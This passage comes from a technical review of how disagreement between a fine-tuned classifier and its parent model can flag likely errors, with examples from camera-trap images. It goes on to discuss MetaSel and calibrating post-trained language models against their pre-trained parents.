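A strong disagreement can distort the choice of temperature. Suppose the fine-tuned model gave a third picture logits of 0, 2 and 0, while the parent still gave 2, 1 and 0. Raising the temperature would then always lower KL, because the parent gives "badger" less than a third of the probability, so treating all three labels as equally likely is closer to the parent than favouring "badger". A few such pictures can push the shared temperature too high, which is why Luo, Lin and colleagues give them less weight. A single temperature also removes only the general rise in confidence, so KL will still be high on pictures where confidence rose unusually far.

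Another method rescales each picture's logits separately. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The paper is about distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In one example, a student whose logits are close to the teacher's has a loss of 0.1749 but wrongly answers "bird", while another student has a loss of 0.3457 but correctly answers "dog". After the logits are standardised, the student that answers correctly has the lower loss. *CARE* (2026) also standardises logits this way before computing KL between two image classifiers.

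Standardisation makes the two models' logits on picture A identical, but it also discards useful information about confidence. With only two labels, such as "animal" and "empty", the standardised logits are always 1 and −1, so comparing them shows only whether the models' answers differ. A shared temperature preserves more of the differences in confidence between pictures.

Relative support doesn't need this correction. It depends on the fine-tuned model's answer but not its confidence, and applying one temperature to the parent would change the values without changing their order.

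The main limitation of relative support is that it cannot rank the pictures on which the models agree. It also doesn't distinguish doubt between two classes from doubt among many, as Luo, Lin and colleagues point out. Suppose the parent gives fox 0.48 and badger 0.46, and the fine-tuned model answers "badger". Relative support is 0.96. It would also be 0.96 if the parent had spread its probability over ten species, with 0.12 for fox and 0.115 for badger.

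### Whether logits are better than probabilities

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues prefer logits because they show differences in confidence even when both models choose the same label. They argue that converting logits to probabilities can hide information, and that a single extreme logit can push one probability close to 1 and the rest close to 0. They also cite experiments in which logits revealed errors better than softmax probabilities did.

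The first reason favours logits over labels, but probabilities show differences in confidence too. As for hidden information, the softmax formula implies

$$\ln p_k = v_k - \ln \sum_j e^{v_j}.$$

The log probabilities are therefore the logits with the same constant subtracted from each, so they preserve the differences between logits and lose only their overall level.

That level can be misleading. If the parent's logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the fine-tuned model's are 5, 4 and 3, the probabilities are identical, but the logit difference is 3 for every label and its length is 5.2, more than for picture A or B. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) notes that networks with consistent predictions can have very different logits for this reason, and suggests subtracting a normalising value, such as the mean or maximum, from each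 network's logits. The group should do this before ranking pictures by the length of the logit difference. The problem is less serious for Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' method, because a trained error predictor could learn to ignore the overall level.

The level seems to be a poor predictor of errors on its own, though it may still help in combination with other signals. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) tested two scores that depend on the level, the largest logit and an "energy" score based on $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Both scores ranked errors less well than the model's highest probability in all 12 combinations of two kinds of fine-tuned image classifier and six datasets. For one classifier on ImageNet, the largest logit scored 0.765 and energy 0.727, compared with 0.862 for the highest probability.

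Extreme logits are a concern partly because of limited numerical precision. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that when a computer stores few decimal places, softmax probabilities stop changing as the largest logit increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

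Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite experiments from *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), in which a network trained on logits to detect errors did much better than a softmax baseline. Some of the advantage may come from training a detector, so the result does not show that logits would beat log-probabilities as inputs to the same detector. Logits with their mean subtracted and log-probabilities are both reasonable choices.

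### When the parent cannot give the same labels

All of these measures require the two models to score the same labels. Merging the more detailed labels, as with the red and grey squirrels, does not help if the parent was trained on unrelated classes or has no classification layer.

The group could train a probe, a new final layer on top of the parent's unchanged features, using the same labelled pictures as for fine-tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, compared probes with full fine-tuning for predicting properties of molecules. On molecules like those in the training set, the probes were on average 37% less accurate than networks trained from scratch, while the fine-tuned models were 17.8% more accurate. On molecules with extreme properties, the probes were 7.8% more accurate than networks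 trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned models were 5.6% more accurate.

If the same were true of camera-trap pictures, disagreements on familiar pictures would mostly be mistakes by the probe. Disagreement could be more informative on unusual pictures, where the probe and the fine-tuned model are about equally accurate. But the molecular parent had learned to predict energies and forces, which are very different from the properties the probes had to predict. A parent trained on animals should need less adjustment.

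Some parents, such as CLIP and BioCLIP 2, can score a list of species names without new training. For multiple-choice questions, a language model's scores for the answer letters can serve as logits.

The available evidence on CLIP is discouraging, though it does not come from comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent. Subramanyam and colleagues trained a comparison model that used the original classifier's early features and learned to match pictures with descriptions of each class. They scored error detection with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, disagreement with this comparison model scored 0.46, compared with 0.28 for the classifier's own entropy. Disagreement detected errors poorly when they instead used CLIP without further training as the comparison model.

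They attribute the failure to differences between CLIP's features and the classifier's. The classifier had not been fine-tuned from CLIP, so a true parent might do better. However, sharing more features does not always help, since their trained comparison model did worse when it took features from the classifier's later layers.

The group could also avoid labels by comparing internal features. If $h_0(x)$ and $h_1(x)$ are the parent's and fine-tuned model's features for picture $x$, the simplest measure is the distance $\lVert h_1(x) - h_0(x) \rVert$. This distance can be large even when the models give the same answer, because fine-tuning might, for instance, rotate all the features while the final layer compensates exactly. It is also undefined if the two models have different numbers of features.

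Deng and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. For each test picture, they find the most similar pictures in a reference set, once using each model's features. If $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the two sets of neighbours, the Jaccard similarity is

$$\frac{|N_0 \cap N_1|}{|N_0 \cup N_1|}.$$

If a picture has ten neighbours under each model and the models share six of the 14 distinct neighbours, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Rotating the features does not change which pictures are neighbours. The preferred version also gives more weight to neighbours ranked near the top.

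They used this similarity to adjust each picture's confidence, fitting the adjustment on labelled examples. Their scores for ranking errors, averaged over the datasets, were:

- 0.911 for the classifier's unadjusted confidence
- 0.910 with a similarity measure that allows for rotation but does not directly compare sets of neighbours
- 0.926 with Jaccard similarity
- 0.927 with their preferred version.

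The gain varied widely. One classifier's score rose from 0.778 to 0.890 on blurred pictures from a ten-class dataset, while the score for the same type of classifier fell slightly, from 0.794 to 0.792, on sketches of ImageNet objects.

For these tests, Deng and colleagues used a large CLIP model, which was not the classifiers' parent. They also tried 23 pre-trained models, including some with the same architecture and pre-training data as the parents. All 23 improved on unadjusted confidence on average, but larger models trained on more data generally helped more. The best comparison models were those whose features could be used to classify the new pictures accurately from their nearest neighbours. A parent is more likely to be useful if its features also have this property.

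Deng and colleagues also prove, for a regression problem, that the fine-tuned model's error is at most

$$(C + \lVert w \rVert)\,\lVert h_1(x) - U h_0(x) \rVert + C,$$

where $w$ is its final layer, $U$ is a rotation that lines up the two sets of features, and $C$ limits how far the final layers differ after that rotation. The proof assumes that the pre-trained model is right about $x$. It therefore gives no assurance that similar features mean a correct answer when both models could be wrong.

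Changes in features may be better for identifying unfamiliar inputs than for identifying individual errors. Zhang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the distribution of features for whole groups of molecules. The distance was 3.75 for familiar molecules and 6.54 for those with extreme properties, on which predictions were also worse. This suggests that deep networks can change most where they have no training examples, whereas fine-tuning a linear regression does not change the model in directions that the training data does not cover. But a difference between groups does not show that, within one group, the inputs whose features moved furthest are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

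| Measure | Access needed | What it catches | What confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | Each model's top answer | Changed answers | Near-ties; labels with different levels of detail |
| Logit difference | All logits from both models | Changes in any score, even if the answer stays the same | A constant added to every logit; higher confidence; changes in irrelevant labels |
| KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence | All probabilities from both models | Changes in the probabilities of plausible labels | Higher confidence without a change of answer |
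| Relative support | The fine-tuned model's answer and the parent's probabilities | Answers the parent considers much less likely than its own | A parent with no clear preference; it is always 1 when the models agree |
| Feature distance | Internal features from both models | Changes inside the network, without needing shared labels | Rotated or rescaled features; changes that do not affect the answer |
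| Neighbour similarity | Internal features and a set of reference pictures | Pictures that the models group differently | A parent whose features suit the new task poorly; pictures containing several objects |

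## Training an error predictor on the outputs of both models

If the conservation group can't decide which measure of disagreement to trust, it can train a small predictor on labelled examples to combine several of them. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do this with MetaSel, a neural network that takes in both models' outputs on a picture and estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model has misclassified it. The volunteers would label the 300 pictures with the highest estimates.

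A trained predictor doesn't depend on the assumption that disagreement makes an error more likely. If a fine-tuned model made most of its errors where it agreed with its parent, MetaSel could learn that from the examples and move those pictures up the ranking. It could therefore work well even where the assumption is wrong. That is good for the volunteers, but it makes a successful ranking weak evidence for the assumption.

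### Six features and a small network

For each picture, MetaSel uses six features:

- the parent's logits
- the fine-tuned model's logits
- the difference between the two for each label
- whether the two models give the same label
- an ODIN score from the parent
- an ODIN score from the fine-tuned model

With 10 labels this makes 33 numbers, and with 100 labels it makes 303. The third and fourth features add no information beyond the logits, but listing them separately means the network doesn't have to learn the comparison, which could matter when it has few errors to learn from. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried adding a description of the image itself, taken from VGG-16, a standard image network. This didn't improve the predictions, perhaps because the logits already reflect what matters about the image.

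ODIN (Out-of-Distribution detector for Neural networks), which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, estimates how closely a picture resembles a model's training data. It divides the logits by a large temperature $\tau$, which brings the probabilities closer together. It then changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the model's top probability, and runs the model again on the altered picture $\tilde{x}$:

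$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ln p_{\hat{y}}(x;\tau)\right), \qquad \mathrm{ODIN}(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};\tau).$$

Here $p_k(x;\tau)$ is the model's probability for label $k$ at temperature $\tau$, and $\hat{y}$ is its predicted label. The pixel change tends to raise the top probability more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, so a high score suggests a familiar picture.

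The ODIN score also reflects ordinary confidence. With a temperature of 10 and no change to the pixels, the fine-tuned model's top probability would be 0.44 on picture A, where it was confident in "fox", and 0.35 on picture B, where it rated "badger" only slightly above another animal. Picture B gets the lower score only because the model gives two animals similar probabilities. ODIN could therefore help find errors even if it measured familiarity poorly.

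Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect errors to be rarest when both ODIN scores are high. When only the parent's score is high, they still expect errors to be less likely than when both scores are low, because the knowledge that the fine-tuned model kept from its parent should help. The parent's score alone might be high for a picture from the group's new camera that looks like those from its older cameras.

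ODIN could also help with the night-time badgers that both models label as foxes. If nearly all the fine-tuning pictures were taken in daylight, a low ODIN score from the fine-tuned model could move those badgers up the ranking.

The network that combines the features is small. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at each position along the list of numbers, and two or three more layers turn the result into a probability. It isn't obvious why a convolution should suit a list of logits, because the order of the labels is arbitrary. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose the design after some experimenting because it gave satisfactory results.

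### Where the training examples come from

To train MetaSel, the group needs pictures for which it knows whether the fine-tuned model is right. The fine-tuning set works, but it is small. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore add labelled test images from the parent's original setting. For the group, these would be pictures from its older cameras that the parent did not train on.

Many of those pictures will look nothing like the new camera's, so MetaSel's training procedure drops any whose ODIN score falls below a threshold. The procedure uses a validation set to choose a threshold that accepts 95% of the pictures that belong to the new setting and as few others as possible. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that adding the remaining pictures made MetaSel significantly more accurate in a preliminary study.

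Neither set of examples is quite like the pictures that MetaSel will have to rank. The fine-tuned model was trained on the correct labels for the fine-tuning set, so it makes few errors there. Suppose that out of 1,000 fine-tuning pictures, the parent is right on 700 and the fine-tuned model on 990. The fine-tuned model then makes at least 290 repairs and only 10 errors, so at most 3.3% of the disagreements can be errors. On 1,000 new pictures, a fine-tuned model with the same parent was right on 900, shared 30 errors with the parent, and was wrong on 24.1% of the disagreements. A predictor trained only on the fine-tuning set would have just 10 errors to learn from and would greatly underestimate the risk of error.

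The pictures from the older cameras probably have the opposite bias, because they come from the setting the parent was made for. If the parent is right on 900 out of 1,000 and the fine-tuned model on 800, regressions outnumber repairs by 100, so the fine-tuned model must be wrong on more than half of the disagreements. Mixing the two sets may partly cancel their biases. But the mixture may not match the new camera, and its proportions depend on how many of the older pictures pass the filter.

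The group could avoid the first bias by keeping some labelled pictures out of fine-tuning and training the predictor on those. That would leave fewer pictures for the classifier.

### The experiment

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues trained parent models on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They then altered copies of the images in one of seven ways, by changing the brightness, saturation or contrast, or by adding spatter, Gaussian noise, speckle noise or JPEG compression. They trained each fine-tuned model on images with one kind of alteration and tested it on the collection's 10,000 test images, altered in the same way.

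The alterations come in five severities, and the experiment used the middle three. At the lowest severity, the fine-tuned model would be almost identical to its parent, and at the highest, even people struggle to recognise the images. Four collections, seven alterations and three severities allow 84 fine-tuned models, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues included only 68, leaving out the cases where fine-tuning couldn't produce an accurate model.

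They compared MetaSel with ten existing methods for choosing which inputs to label, and their journal version raises the number to 11. Three of the ten use only the model's probabilities. The best known is DeepGini, which is high when the probabilities are spread out:

$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2.$$

It gives 0.09 for picture A and 0.61 for picture B. The other two are Vanilla Softmax, which is 1 minus the highest probability, and the margin. Three more baselines, called surprise adequacy measures, compare the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on the training data.

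NNS (Nearest Neighbor Smoothing) averages the model's probabilities for a picture with those for similar pictures in the test set. DATIS (Distance-Aware Test Input Selection) instead uses similar labelled pictures from the training set and gives the closest ones more weight. Its score is the total weight of the strongest other label divided by that of the label the model predicts. For example, if "badger" has a weight of 0.6 and "fox" 0.3, the score is 2 when the model predicts "fox", which suggests an error, and 0.5 when it predicts "badger".

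The last two baselines, like MetaSel, train a separate predictor. TestRank combines the model's logits with information about similar inputs. Meta-model trains five more networks with the same design as the model under test but different starting weights, and counts how many give a different label from that model. It combines that count with an uncertainty score in a logistic regression. Demir, whose thesis covers Meta-model, reports that it ranked errors better than the leading methods.

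Meta-model is the most interesting comparison because it also relies on disagreement. Its extra networks are trained from different starting points, so they may be less likely than a parent to share the fine-tuned model's mistakes. But the group would have to train five networks, whereas it already has the parent.

### How much better the rankings were

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues score each ranking by test relative coverage (TRC), the number of errors found divided by the most that the labelling budget could have found:

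$$\mathrm{TRC} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\min(\text{budget},\ \text{all errors})}.$$

If the volunteers labelled 300 pictures and found 240 of the 800 errors, the TRC would be 0.8. The minimum in the denominator allows a perfect score even when there are more errors than labels. It also makes TRC fall at first as the budget grows, because the easiest errors are found early, and then rise once the budget exceeds the number of errors.

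On the 23 models with medium-severity alterations, MetaSel's TRC never fell below 0.61 at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% or 10%, while Meta-model's lowest TRC was under 0.3. With the group's 300 labels, a TRC of 0.61 would mean finding 183 errors, compared with about 30 in a random sample.

The improvement figures need more care. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues divide MetaSel's gain by the distance between the best baseline and a perfect score:

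$$\frac{\mathrm{TRC}_{\text{MetaSel}} - \mathrm{TRC}_{\text{best baseline}}}{1 - \mathrm{TRC}_{\text{best baseline}}}.$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 therefore counts as a 30% improvement, because it closes 0.12 of the 0.40 gap. The number of errors found rises by 20%. The averages below come from their results for individual models at medium severity.

| Images | Models | 1% budget | 3% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
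|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 33% | 41% | 37% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 42% | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 28% | 17% | 21% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 6% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| All | 23 | 30.09% | 33.13% | 33.35% | 27.7% |

These percentages can exaggerate small differences when the best baseline is already close to perfect. A 1% budget allows only 100 labels, so finding 99 errors instead of 96 would count as a 75% improvement, while finding 40 instead of 20 would count as only 25%. The largest improvement in the experiment was 75%, on JPEG-compressed digits at the 1% budget.

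On CIFAR-100 at the 1% budget, however, MetaSel tied with the best baseline on three of the four models because both had a TRC at or close to 1. Each tie counts as zero improvement, although neither method had much room to improve. Without these ties, the average improvement would be 34.6% instead of 30.09%.

Comparing MetaSel with the best baseline in each case is a demanding test, because nobody could know in advance which baseline that would be. Meta-model was the best baseline in 43 of the 92 combinations of model and budget, DATIS in 27 and NNS in 15. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also compared MetaSel with Meta-model alone, and found average improvements ranging from 33.36% at a 10% budget to 45.77% at 1%.

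The improvements of 28.46% to 56.18% reported in the paper's abstract also come from comparisons with one baseline at a time, on images with weaker or stronger alterations. MetaSel improved on Meta-model by 30.97% to 45.07% across the four budgets for weaker alterations, and by 28.46% to 41.23% for stronger ones. Its advantage therefore isn't limited to one severity of alteration.

The statistical tests are less informative than they look because results at different budgets are not independent. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report significant differences from every baseline, using paired results at budgets from 1% to 100%. The first 3% of a ranking, for example, includes the first 1%.

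MetaSel is slower than the simplest methods but fast enough for this use. Ranking a whole test set took between 10 and 278 seconds, compared with 1 to 27 seconds for DeepGini. Most of the extra time is spent computing ODIN, which requires gradients from both models. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe MetaSel as more efficient than Meta-model, which is true of their largest network, where ranking took 278 seconds against Meta-model's 382 and training the predictor took about 15 minutes against 130. On CIFAR-10, however, MetaSel took twice as long to rank the images, at 51 seconds against 25. For the group, any of these times would be trivial compared with the time people need to label 300 pictures.

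### How much of the gain comes from disagreement

MetaSel differs from the baselines by using the parent's outputs, ODIN scores, a trained network and extra labelled images. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

The comparison with TestRank gives some evidence that using the parent helps. TestRank also trains on the fine-tuned model's logits, yet it was the best baseline in only one of the 92 combinations, so training a predictor on those logits is evidently not enough by itself. But TestRank and MetaSel also differ in their other features and their networks, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do not describe giving TestRank the filtered source images.

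The comparison with Meta-model has a similar problem. Meta-model reduces the outputs of five independent networks to a count from 0 to 5, while MetaSel has the parent's score for every label. MetaSel's better results therefore don't show that disagreement with a parent is more informative than disagreement with five independent networks. A fairer test would give both predictors the same kind of information.

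An ablation measures a feature's contribution directly, by removing the feature and seeing how much worse the predictor becomes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran one on a limited number of datasets and models. They say the results "confirm the contribution of each individual feature", but they give the figures only in a replication package, which they promise to link to on acceptance.

Even those figures might not show what the parent adds if they came from removing one feature at a time. The network could still work out the logit difference and the label comparison from the two sets of logits, so removing either feature would take away little information. To measure what the parent adds, an ablation has to remove everything that depends on it: its logits, the logit difference, the label comparison and its ODIN score. That would leave the fine-tuned model's logits and ODIN score. If a predictor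 trained on those two features ranked errors just as well, the parent would be unnecessary.

The ablation also needs to separate the benefit of the parent's outputs from the benefit of measuring disagreement. The parent's logits might help because they show that a picture is hard for both models. Suppose the parent gives "fox" 0.40 and "badger" 0.38, while the fine-tuned model gives "fox" 0.80. The labels match, but the parent's uncertainty could still be a reason to check the picture. A predictor could learn this from the parent's logits without comparing the two models.

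Comparing the fine-tuned models' error rates where the labels differed and where they matched would be much simpler and would test the theory more directly, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report neither rate. Their TRC figures don't show whether disagreement makes an error more likely for every model or only for some.

The experiment also limits the conclusion by including only cases in which fine-tuning worked. For each collection, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues chose a fine-tuning set large enough for the fine-tuned model to outperform both its parent and a network trained from scratch on the same images. This took between 6,000 and 20,000 labelled images, or 10% to 40% of the number used to train the parent. Few conservation groups will label that many pictures from one camera.

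At medium severity, the excluded models are those for CIFAR-10 with changed contrast or Gaussian noise, and for CIFAR-100 with either kind of noise or JPEG compression. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to test models that someone would deploy. But a group with a few hundred labels could easily end up with a poor fine-tuned model and not realise it. Jeon and colleagues' naively fine-tuned camera-trap models, for instance, were much less accurate than their parent. The experiment doesn't show how well MetaSel would rank the errors of such a model.

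### Copies of the same image in training and testing

Another concern is that MetaSel may be tested on altered copies of images it was trained on. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues made each altered test image from a source test image, and the unaltered source test images can enter MetaSel's training set with their labels. For example, MetaSel might learn that the fine-tuned model misclassifies a particular photograph of a cat, and then rank a slightly noisier copy of it.

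MetaSel never receives the photograph itself, but it could still benefit. If the alteration is slight, the altered and unaltered copies will produce similar logits. Some images, such as a shirt that looks like a coat, are also hard to classify in any version. The network could therefore do well on the altered copy by repeating its answer for the unaltered one. A network this small can't memorise thousands of images exactly, but even a partial match could rank some errors higher.

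The ODIN filter may increase the overlap because it keeps source images that resemble those from the new setting. An unaltered image is most likely to pass the filter when it is nearly identical to its altered copy. DeepGini and the other probability scores aren't trained on labelled images, so they can't benefit from the overlap.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe no step that removes these pairs, but they may have removed them without reporting it. The code would show whether MetaSel's training set included the unaltered copies of the images it later ranked.

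To test how much the overlap matters, one could split the 10,000 source test images in half and train MetaSel twice, once on the unaltered images from each half. Both versions would then rank the altered images from the second half. They would have about the same amount of training data, but only the version trained on the second half would have been trained on the originals of the images it ranked. If the version trained on the first half still beat the baselines by a similar margin, the overlap could not explain MetaSel's advantage.

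The split would not measure how much the parent contributes, so it doesn't replace the ablation. It also would not show how well MetaSel works under natural changes. In this experiment, the new setting contains the same kinds of photographs as the old one, all altered in the same way. Photographs from a new camera would have different animals, backgrounds and lighting, which can also change from one picture to the next.

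### Evidence from 2026

Two 2026 papers compare many methods for ranking test inputs, but neither tests MetaSel. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its proposed method, DuFP, with 23 baselines. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) cite MetaSel in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*. They mostly train classifiers directly on the data in question, which leaves no parent model for MetaSel to use.

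These papers still help in judging MetaSel's baselines. Li and colleagues tested 22 methods besides their own at ranking six sets of images or texts. Each set had a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version (adversarial inputs contain small changes designed to cause errors). Margin and the entropy of the model's probabilities had an average rank of 5.8, DeepGini had 6.3, and a version of DATIS had 7.9. DATIS ranked below DeepGini on all six corrupted sets.

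This differs from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' experiment, where DATIS was often the strongest baseline. The training data may explain the difference, because DATIS compares each input with labelled training examples. Li and colleagues' models were trained on clean data, so DATIS had to compare corrupted inputs with clean ones. A fine-tuned model's training set already contains images from the new setting, which should be closer matches for the test inputs. The two experiments also use different scores. Li and colleagues evaluate the ranking of the whole test set, while TRC at a 1% budget depends only on the first few images.

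Liu and colleagues come closer to isolating disagreement. They compare a trained network with 29 checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in its training. For each input, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the final network's probabilities and each checkpoint's, then average the results over the checkpoints. A parent resembles the first checkpoint of fine-tuning, although its training data came from another setting.

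They score rankings by how quickly the errors accumulate, relative to a perfect ranking, which scores 1. Across 14 combinations of dataset and network:

- DeepGini, which needs only the final network, averaged 0.883.
- Disagreement with earlier checkpoints averaged 0.885.
- Disagreement combined with the final network's margin averaged 0.888.
- Disagreement with checkpoints chosen by a special rule averaged 0.903.
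- The full method, with both the rule and the margin, averaged 0.909.

Disagreement alone was hardly better than DeepGini. The choice of checkpoints made more difference than adding the margin. The selection rule picks checkpoints that differ in how evenly their final layer's weights separate the classes. On film reviews classified by one type of network, it raised the score from 0.715 to 0.851.

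This suggests that the usefulness of disagreement depends heavily on which model the fine-tuned model is compared with. MetaSel uses a single parent model, which the group will have chosen because it was a good starting point for fine-tuning, but it may not be the best model for revealing errors. If the group saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, it could compare the final model with those as well.

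Liu and colleagues tried something similar with two small language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They compared the final models only with checkpoints from fine-tuning, and counted an output as an error if its wording overlapped too little with the reference text. Their method scored 0.706 on one model, the best of any method, and 0.587 on the other, slightly below the best score of 0.596.

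## What language models show about disagreement with the parent

Developers of open language models often release both a parent model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained model that has also learned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Several groups have compared such pairs since 2025, mostly to correct the post-trained model's confidence rather than to find its errors. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether disagreement with the parent predicts errors.

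Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions. The answer letters take the place of fox and badger, and the model's confidence is the probability of the letter it chooses. To measure calibration, the researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each group with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

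$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\rvert.$$

If a model gave every answer a confidence of 95% and got 70% of them right, its ECE would be 25%.

### Why post-training makes models overconfident

In pre-training, the penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose for some type of question, A is right 60% of the time and B the other 40%. The average penalty is smallest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6.

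Training that rewards only correct answers instead pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. A model that answers A with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest when $p = 1$.

Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models become overconfident before they are trained with rewards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three successive versions of a Llama model on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 25.1% after preference training and 25.2% after reinforcement learning. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise for OLMo 2 on trivia questions, from 16.3% to 19.6% to 21.2%. In both cases, more than half of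 the final ECE was present after supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses the same penalty as pre-training.

Other causes that Tan and colleagues list from earlier work include forgetting and overlap between the fine-tuning data and the pre-training data. The overlap could matter because the fine-tuning loss barely penalizes overconfidence when the model already knows most of the answers.

### Fitting a temperature to the parent

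Temperature scaling, the standard correction, usually chooses the temperature $\tau$ that minimises the average of $-\ln p$ over labelled questions, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Luo and colleagues instead chose the $\tau$ that minimised the KL divergence between the post-trained model and its parent over all the questions, and the post-trained models became underconfident.

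The parent's confidence applies only to its own answer. If the parent gives B a probability of 60% and the post-trained model chooses C, that 60% doesn't estimate the chance that C is right. If the parent is right on 70% of questions with an average confidence of 70%, and the post-trained model is right on 90%, lowering the post-trained model's average confidence to match the parent's would leave it 20 points too low. In general, matching a calibrated parent's average confidence leaves a calibration error at least as large as the gain in accuracy, which is repairs minus regressions as a share of all questions.

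The method that Luo and colleagues propose, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore leaves the disagreements out. It chooses the temperature that minimises

$$\sum_{n \in \text{agreements}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\big),$$

where $p_n$ are the parent's probabilities on question $n$ and $z_n$ the post-trained model's logits. The resulting temperature then applies to every answer, including those on which the models disagree.

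DACA was also effective on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. With a separate temperature fitted for each subject, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with labels. This is plausible because each subject had few questions for fitting, and the parent gives a probability for every option, while a label gives only the correct letter.

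Some of the remaining 8.60% is probably noise. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, roughly 250 per subject, so dividing a subject's answers into ten equal groups would put about 25 in each. If every answer in a group has a 75% chance of being right, the group's accuracy will typically differ from 75% by about 7 points. So even a perfectly calibrated model would have a sizeable ECE if it were measured one subject at a time.

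DACA also worked when the pre-trained model wasn't the fine-tuned model's parent. OpenAI doesn't release the parent of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small pre-trained models from other developers. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.23% to 6.99% with Gemma-3-12B, 7.82% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.98% with Llama-3-8B. The better calibrated the small model was, the lower GPT-4o's ECE became. This is useful for anyone who can't obtain the parent, but it also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on shared weights. Disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemma can't mark a place where fine-tuning moved Gemma's decision boundary, because GPT-4o wasn't fine-tuned from Gemma.

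Leaving out disagreements doesn't guarantee the right temperature either. In one of the earlier examples of 1,000 pictures, the parent was right on 700 and the models agreed on 750, of which both were right on 680. A parent that gave every picture a confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated overall. But accuracy on the agreements is 91%, so a temperature fitted to them would still leave the fine-tuned model about 20 points underconfident on them. DACA needs a parent that is more confident where the models agree, and its results suggest that pre-trained language models often are.

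### When the best temperature is infinite

Luo and colleagues also make a stronger claim about disagreements in their Proposition 3.3. They claim that if a question has $k$ options and the parent gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/k$, the temperature that best matches the parent on that question is infinite, which would make all the options equally likely.

This is correct with two options, because the post-trained model gives its own choice more than 50% at any finite temperature, while the parent gives that choice less than 50%. The post-trained model gets closest to the parent at infinite temperature, where it gives each option 50%. The two-option case comes up in practice because DACA handles free-text answers by asking whether the answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions,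 this lowered the ECE from 31.0% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but only from 47.2% to 25.4% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The proposition can fail when there are three options. Suppose the post-trained model's logits are 2, 1.9 and −5, and the parent's probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The post-trained model chooses the first option, but the parent gives that option a probability of less than a third. An infinite temperature would raise the third option's probability to 33%, although both models give it 1% or less.

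Luo, Lin and colleagues derive the exact condition in their work on SupportCal, published in September 2026. With $\beta = 1/\tau$, the KL divergence for one question is

$$\ell(\beta) = \ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_k} - \beta \sum_k p_k z_k + \text{constant}.$$

Its slope is the average logit under the post-trained model's softened probabilities, minus the average logit under the parent's probabilities. An infinite temperature corresponds to $\beta = 0$, where the softened probabilities are all equal, so the slope there is

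$$\ell'(0) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_k z_k - \sum_k p_k z_k.$$

The curve bends upwards everywhere unless the logits are all equal. If the slope at $\beta = 0$ is negative, the minimum is at a positive $\beta$, so the best temperature is finite. If the slope is zero or positive, the minimum is at $\beta = 0$, where the temperature is infinite. The best temperature is therefore finite exactly when the parent's weighted average of the logits is higher than their plain average.

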